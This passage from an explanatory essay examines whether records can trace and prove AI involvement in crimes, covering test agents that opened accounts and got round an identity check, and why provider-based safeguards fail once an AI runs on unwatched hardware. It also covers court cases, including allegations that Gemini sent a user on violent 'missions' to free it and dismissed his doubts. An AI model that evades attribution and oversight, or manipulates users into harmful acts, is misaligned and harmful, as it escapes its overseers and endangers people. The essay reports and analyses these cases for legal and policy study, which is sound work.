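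Some of the 2026 incidents provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The agent in AISI's test created working email and GitHub accounts. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 couldn't find the money for the phone number it needed to register an email address, but it found another email service that let it register without one. One company's identity check slowed the agent but didn't stop it. These agents were running on machines that AISI or Anthropic controlled and logged, so they are not examples of self-replication.

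### Whether one weak link is enough

People who trust records can point out that many parties hold them. To remove every trace of its involvement, the AI in the parcel case would have to tamper with the provider's log, the marketplace's database, the payment records and the freelancer's phone. Demir's warning survived the agent's attempt to clean up its code because the warning was already on a page that others could read.

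The sceptical answer is that an AI doesn't have to defeat every record, because a trace is a chain and fails if one necessary link is missing. Suppose that a trace needs three records, and that each has a 70% chance of being available and accurate. All three will be usable about 34% of the time. If the police have a second route that relies on three other records, at least one of the two will work about 57% of the time. (The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each record fails independently.)

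The weak point in this argument for having several mechanisms is the assumption that they are independent. Agent IDs, log searches and watermarks all usually depend on the model's provider. An AI running on unwatched hardware may have no provider to issue an ID, keep a log or add a watermark, so moving to such hardware can remove all three safeguards. A fourth mechanism that depends on the provider would not help in that case.

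The records kept by the freelancer, the marketplace and the payment firm would survive the AI's move to other hardware. But like the records in the cases of saboteurs recruited online, they would mostly identify the person who did the errand. If no one was monitoring the agent, the police could therefore have good evidence of what happened but very little about the AI behind it.

The evidence varies in strength, so the table below labels each entry. "Measured" means researchers tested a mechanism and published how often it worked. "Observed" means a real incident showed the mechanism working or failing. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning alone.

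| Mechanism | Hosted agent | In-house agent | Unwatched agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent ID | Argued: leads to the session if the marketplace asked for the ID and nobody had lent it | Argued: works if the developer gives each agent its own ID | Argued: nobody has to issue an ID |
| Search of the provider's logs | Measured: finds most sessions with a canary, but few conversations after informed rewriting | Observed: developers found their own agents' attacks, after delays of a week to at least six months | Argued: there is no provider's log to search |
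| Mark on the instruction | Measured: detectable in long text, even after some paraphrasing | Argued: the developer decides whether its test models add a mark | Argued: whoever runs the model can leave the mark out |
| Person, payment and marketplace | Observed: people on GitHub had the messages, but only AISI's records identified the agent | Observed: Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's and confirmed the link | Argued: likely to find the person hired, less likely to find the AI or its operator |

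## Does a record of the AI's words show that it caused the act?

If every record in the parcel case survived unaltered, the police would have the session, the errand and the message on the freelancer's phone. They would know what the AI wrote and when she read it, but they would still have to show that she acted because of it. Showing this is fairly easy for a paid errand but much harder when an AI only persuades someone.

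### Poison in the glass

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the "but for" test. In the English case of *R v White* (1910), a man put poison in his mother's drink. She died soon afterwards, but of heart failure, before the poison could have had any effect. The glass was strong evidence of what he did and what he wanted, but the court convicted him of attempted murder rather than murder because she would have died without the poison.

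A log may prove that a chatbot encouraged a crime that the user would have committed anyway. In Jaswant Singh Chail's case, nobody can test whether he would have given up his plan to kill the Queen if he had not had a chatbot companion.

Even an instruction that passes the test may not count as a cause in law, because courts generally treat an adult's free and informed choice as a new cause. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the first man's manslaughter conviction because the other man had freely chosen to inject himself. So a court also has to know how much the person understood and how free they were to refuse, and a log can help show both.

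### Tricked or willing

Criminal law has one set of rules for using a person who doesn't know about the crime and another for recruiting someone who does.

Because the freelancer knew nothing, she is an innocent agent, and the law treats her act as the act of whoever knowingly used her. The prosecution has to prove that this person intended the crime and caused her to do her part in it. Causation can be proved even if the crime didn't happen as planned. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was still guilty of murder.

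A person who asks a willing recruit to commit a crime may be guilty of solicitation. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, defines solicitation as commanding, encouraging or requesting another person to commit a crime, with the purpose of bringing it about. The offence is complete once the person makes the request, even if the recruit refuses. England has similar offences of encouraging or assisting crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007.

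Solicitation doesn't require proof that the words caused anything. If a human handler had written the messages, a log of them could be most of the prosecution's case. For innocent agency, the log isn't enough on its own, because the prosecution must also prove that the words caused the act.

### Nobody to charge

Both rules assume that a person with a criminal purpose gave the instruction. If the operator in the parcel case wanted the break-in, the rules work well enough. A court could treat the delivery as his own act because he used an AI and a freelancer to get the parcel into the building.

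If he asked only for a report on a rival's prices, they work badly. The freelancer knew nothing, and the operator intended no crime. The AI isn't a "person", which in the Model Penal Code means a human being or, where relevant, a company or similar body. Whoever broke in would be guilty of burglary, but prosecutors might have nobody to charge with planning it. A complete log could make their case harder by proving that the operator never asked for a crime.

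Courts have sometimes tried non-human defendants. El Financiero's *La IA, el crimen y el castigo* (2026) recounts a French case from 1379 in which the authorities tried three sows for allegedly killing a swineherd's son and condemned them to death. They also condemned the rest of the herd as accomplices, because those pigs had run to the scene and their squeals and aggression supposedly proved that they approved of the attack. English law also let the Crown confiscate an animal or object that had caused a death.

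The court treated the herd's noises as approval because that is what they would have meant coming from people. Anyone who reads an AI's log for signs of intent could make the same mistake, and the temptation is stronger because an AI's messages are much more like human speech than squealing is. A sentence such as "I want you to do this" shows what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence of a purpose than the same sentence from a person.

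Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, would rather charge the company, and in September 2026 he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that he wants companies to answer for how they design and control their chatbots. Such a law would give prosecutors a company to charge, but they would still have to show what the chatbot contributed to the crime.

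### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to blame them for all of it, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the weapon itself could properly be blamed.

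Critics reply that people still control the decision to release a machine they can't predict. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog off its lead is responsible if it bites, even if they didn't know whom it would bite. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. People can also demand an explanation or insist that someone change their behavior.

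John Danaher thinks a narrower gap remains. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he argues that people who have suffered harm want to punish someone who deserves it, but that when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. One danger is that they will punish a scapegoat. In the parcel case, this could easily be the freelancer, since she is the one on camera.

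The critics have the better argument about compensation and carelessness, because the common view is that principals answer for their agents even without criminal intent. Their case is weaker when the crime requires intent and nobody had any. Much also depends on what the company knew. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* mentions that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man who had used ChatGPT to detail violent plans against his former partner. A company that can notice such a conversation will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger.

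### A drive to Miami airport

The clearest allegation that an AI directed someone's actions is in *Gavalas v. Google*, which a Florida man's family filed in a California federal court in March 2026. Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, his family's lawyers say the conversations turned into something like a romance within days. He died by suicide that October, and the family alleges that Gemini told him to.

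The complaint alleges that before Gavalas died, Gemini sent him on "missions" to free it from digital captivity. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes one at a storage facility near Miami International Airport. A truck was supposedly going to collect a humanoid robot from a cargo flight, and Gavalas was to intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that destroyed the vehicle, the records and any witnesses. He allegedly drove more than 90 minutes to the site with knives and tactical gear. The complaint says the only reason the attack didn't happen was that no truck appeared.

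If the complaint is accurate, the log is strong evidence that Gemini's messages caused the drive. The truck and its robot were part of a story in the chat, so Gavalas had no other obvious reason to wait for them at that building. The more arbitrary the details that an act shares with an instruction, the harder it is to explain the act without the instruction. This doesn't settle whether the messages caused his delusions or his death. He might have become ill anyway and had delusions about something else.

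Google replied that Gemini "is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm", and that it told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. This claim is relevant to causation as well as product safety. If Gemini repeatedly reminded Gavalas that he was talking to software, Google could argue that he had the information he needed to make his own choice.

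The complaint includes an exchange that suggests otherwise. Gavalas asked whether he and Gemini were in a role-playing experience so realistic that the player couldn't tell it was a game. Gemini allegedly dismissed his doubt. On another occasion, he sent a photograph of a nearby car's licence plate, and Gemini claimed to have checked it and found that the people watching him had followed him home.

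A moment of doubt like this can matter a great deal in court. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the suicide of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. She had encouraged him in text messages for days, but the judge based the conviction on her telling him to go back after he became frightened and abandoned the attempt. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The evidence that she told him this came from a message she later sent to a friend. A chatbot's log would normally record both the doubt and the reply word for word.

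But the public has seen only the passages that the family's lawyers selected and Google's general description of others. A jury would need the whole conversation to judge how often Gemini corrected the story and how often it continued it. No ruling on causation had been reported by the end of November.

Gavalas also shows that the division between tricked and willing people poorly fits someone with delusions. If the truck had arrived and he had attacked it, he would have known he was destroying a vehicle, but he would have been wrong about almost everything else. The Model Penal Code's version of innocent agency covers "irresponsible" people as well as innocent ones, which might include him, but it would still require someone to have used him deliberately.

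### Advice before a shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner is charged with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. Florida prosecutors read his conversations with ChatGPT, and in April 2026 Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him* (Thubron, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

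OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were available from public sources. In October, the company asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the FSU shooting, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Survivors and victims' families then amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

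The point about public sources is an argument about causation. If Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, the shooting would probably have happened without ChatGPT. This is a good answer to a claim that requires "but for" causation, but not to a charge of helping with a crime, because helpers are often replaceable. A getaway driver, for example, can be convicted even if the robbers knew other drivers.

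Uthmeier's comparison with a person has its own weakness, because a human adviser would generally have to know about the plan and mean to help to be guilty of murder. A librarian who answers a stranger's factual questions isn't guilty when the stranger turns out to be planning one. To test the comparison fairly, someone would have to read the conversation in order up to the shooting and ask what a sensible person would have understood by then. The log makes this possible, but everyone who reads it already knows about the shooting, which makes it harder to judge what was clear beforehand.

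Ikner's own lawyers also want the material. In October, they filed a motion asking the state for everything from its investigation and lawsuits against OpenAI that might help him on "guilt or penalty", according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The state is seeking the death penalty, and his trial is due to start on 8 June 2027. American juries can consider almost anything about a defendant's background or the crime as a reason to spare his life, so the defence could use the log at sentencing without proving that ChatGPT caused the shooting.

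The state has to argue that Ikner is guilty of murder and that ChatGPT shares the blame. Both can be true, since a crime can have more than one cause, but anything the state files about ChatGPT's influence may help Ikner's defence. The state's civil case against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, is continuing. La Nación reports that Uthmeier's office confirmed on 28 September that it had asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision.

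### A chatbot used as a diary

Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of lighting a fire above Pacific Palisades, in Los Angeles, in the first minutes of 2025. They said it smouldered underground for six days and then became the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. They used his ChatGPT history as evidence of his state of mind, but nobody claims that ChatGPT told him to start a fire.

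The chat history at his first trial, in June 2026, included thousands of conversations. WSVN's *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* reports that he used ChatGPT as a diary several times a week and in one entry asked why he was so angry all the time. Months before the fire, he also asked it for a picture of a burning city. The jury split 10–2 for acquittal. One juror said afterwards that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to the chatbot all the time herself, Thubron reports.

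Her objection is sound. A diary entry helps identify an arsonist only if arsonists are much more likely than other people to write it, and many people who never start fires ask a chatbot why they are angry.

At the second trial, the jury convicted Rinderknecht on both remaining counts on 20 November after just over two days of deliberation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction of man accused of sparking deadly wildfire* (2026). The judge will sentence him on 17 March 2027, and he faces 5 to 40 years in prison.

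Prosecutors had changed their approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson case* (2026) describes an opening statement that focused less on Rinderknecht's resentment of the rich and more on phone location records, surveillance images and new laboratory tests with lighters. The pictures of fire were still part of the case. UA.News' *Rinderknecht to be retried in the US over the Palisades fire case*, citing the Guardian, reports that the defence had tried and failed to keep descriptions of them out. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, urged jurors to treat his client's angry texts as "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act".

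Jonathan Rinderknecht's phone placed him about 30 feet from the flames, although he had told investigators that he first saw the fire from much further down the trail. CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case* quotes a juror who first thought Rinderknecht was not guilty but changed his mind after reviewing the evidence for almost two days. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence.

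The two verdicts don't show that the chat logs hurt the prosecution in the first trial or helped it in the second, because the charges, the scientific tests and the emphasis on motive had also changed. The judge also told the second jury to ignore how well the fire department had fought the original fire, an issue that had troubled at least one of the first jurors.

The most useful ChatGPT record was probably Rinderknecht's question about fault for a cigarette fire, because of its timing. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* explains that he asked it while he was reporting the blaze and prosecutors called it part of an alibi. Because the fire was already burning, neither the question nor the answer could have caused it. An innocent witness afraid of being blamed might have asked the same thing.

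### What the logs added in each case

Prosecutors can often get such records easily. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the defendant couldn't use legal privilege to withhold documents he had created with Anthropic's Claude while preparing his defence. Claude wasn't a lawyer, his lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also covers only who may read the documents, so prosecutors still have to show what a conversation proves.

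| Case | Sequence | The person's intent | Direction by the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gavalas | The mission allegedly came before the drive | He allegedly set out to intercept a truck | Strongly suggested by the messages in the complaint |
| Florida State | The conversations came before the shooting | The questions may show planning | Disputed: Florida alleges help, and OpenAI describes factual answers |
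| Palisades | The picture came months before the fire, the cigarette question after it began | Prosecutors saw anger and an alibi | Nobody alleges any |

In all three cases, investigators or relatives began with a named person and knew, or could easily find out, which chatbot that person had used. The cases are therefore good tests of whether a log can prove causation, but they are not evidence that police could find a hidden AI. The people in these cases had also chosen to talk to the chatbots, whereas a stranger who receives an errand from an agent may have no earlier conversations that show what she was like before the errand.

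### When the odds have to double

Courts face a similar problem when someone falls ill after exposure to a chemical. A doctor often can't tell whether the chemical caused this patient's illness, so experts compare how common the illness is among people with and without the exposure. The relative risk, *RR*, is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The probability that the exposure caused a particular exposed person's illness is then

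(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

The same formula could in principle apply to an AI's instructions. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 people who never receive encouragement from a chatbot commit a certain crime, compared with 30 of 10,000 similar people who do receive it. The relative risk is 1.5. About 20 of the 30 would have committed the crime anyway, so the other 10, or one third, did so because of the encouragement.

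| Crimes per 10,000 without encouragement | Crimes per 10,000 with encouragement | *RR* | Probability that encouragement caused a given crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 67% |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 95% |

In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50% and a relative risk above 2. An American appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which they refuse to quantify. If it meant a probability of 95%, the relative risk would have to be 20.

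So even if encouragement raised the number of crimes by half, a terrible effect across millions of users, each victim who sued would lose if these statistics were the only evidence.

The formula assumes, among other things, that the two groups are alike apart from the encouragement, and with chatbots they probably wouldn't be. Suppose encouragement has no effect, but people already planning a crime seek it out, so the encouraged group commits three times as many crimes as the other group. The formula would give 67% when the right answer is zero.

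The formula also assumes the chatbot never prevents a crime. Suppose it talks 10 of the original 20 people out of the crime and talks 10 others into it. The total is still 20, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the chatbot caused half of the crimes. This could easily happen with a system that sometimes encourages people and sometimes refers them to a hotline. The formula can also miss crimes that would have happened later without the chatbot.

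The result is also an average for the whole group, so it leaves out what investigators know about one person, such as a 90-minute drive to meet a truck that existed only in a chat. Evidence like that can justify a much higher probability than the average, and proof that the person had already planned the act can justify a lower one.

Suppose that half the people who accept the freelancer's errand leave the parcel at the desk, and that one person in a million would have left it there that morning for some other reason. The relative risk is then 500,000, and the formula gives a 99.9998% probability that the errand caused the delivery. Linking the parcel to the break-in requires separate evidence, such as proof that the burglars used what was inside.

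Nobody knows the relative risk for persuasion. Researchers can't ethically encourage a random half of a group to commit crimes, and serious crimes are so rare that even a large observational study might find only a handful. The models also change every few months, so a rate measured for one might not apply to the next. A provider could count from its logs how often its model encouraged a user to do something violent, but it doesn't see what those users did afterwards. The police see some of the crimes, but they don't know how many other people received the same encouragement and did nothing.
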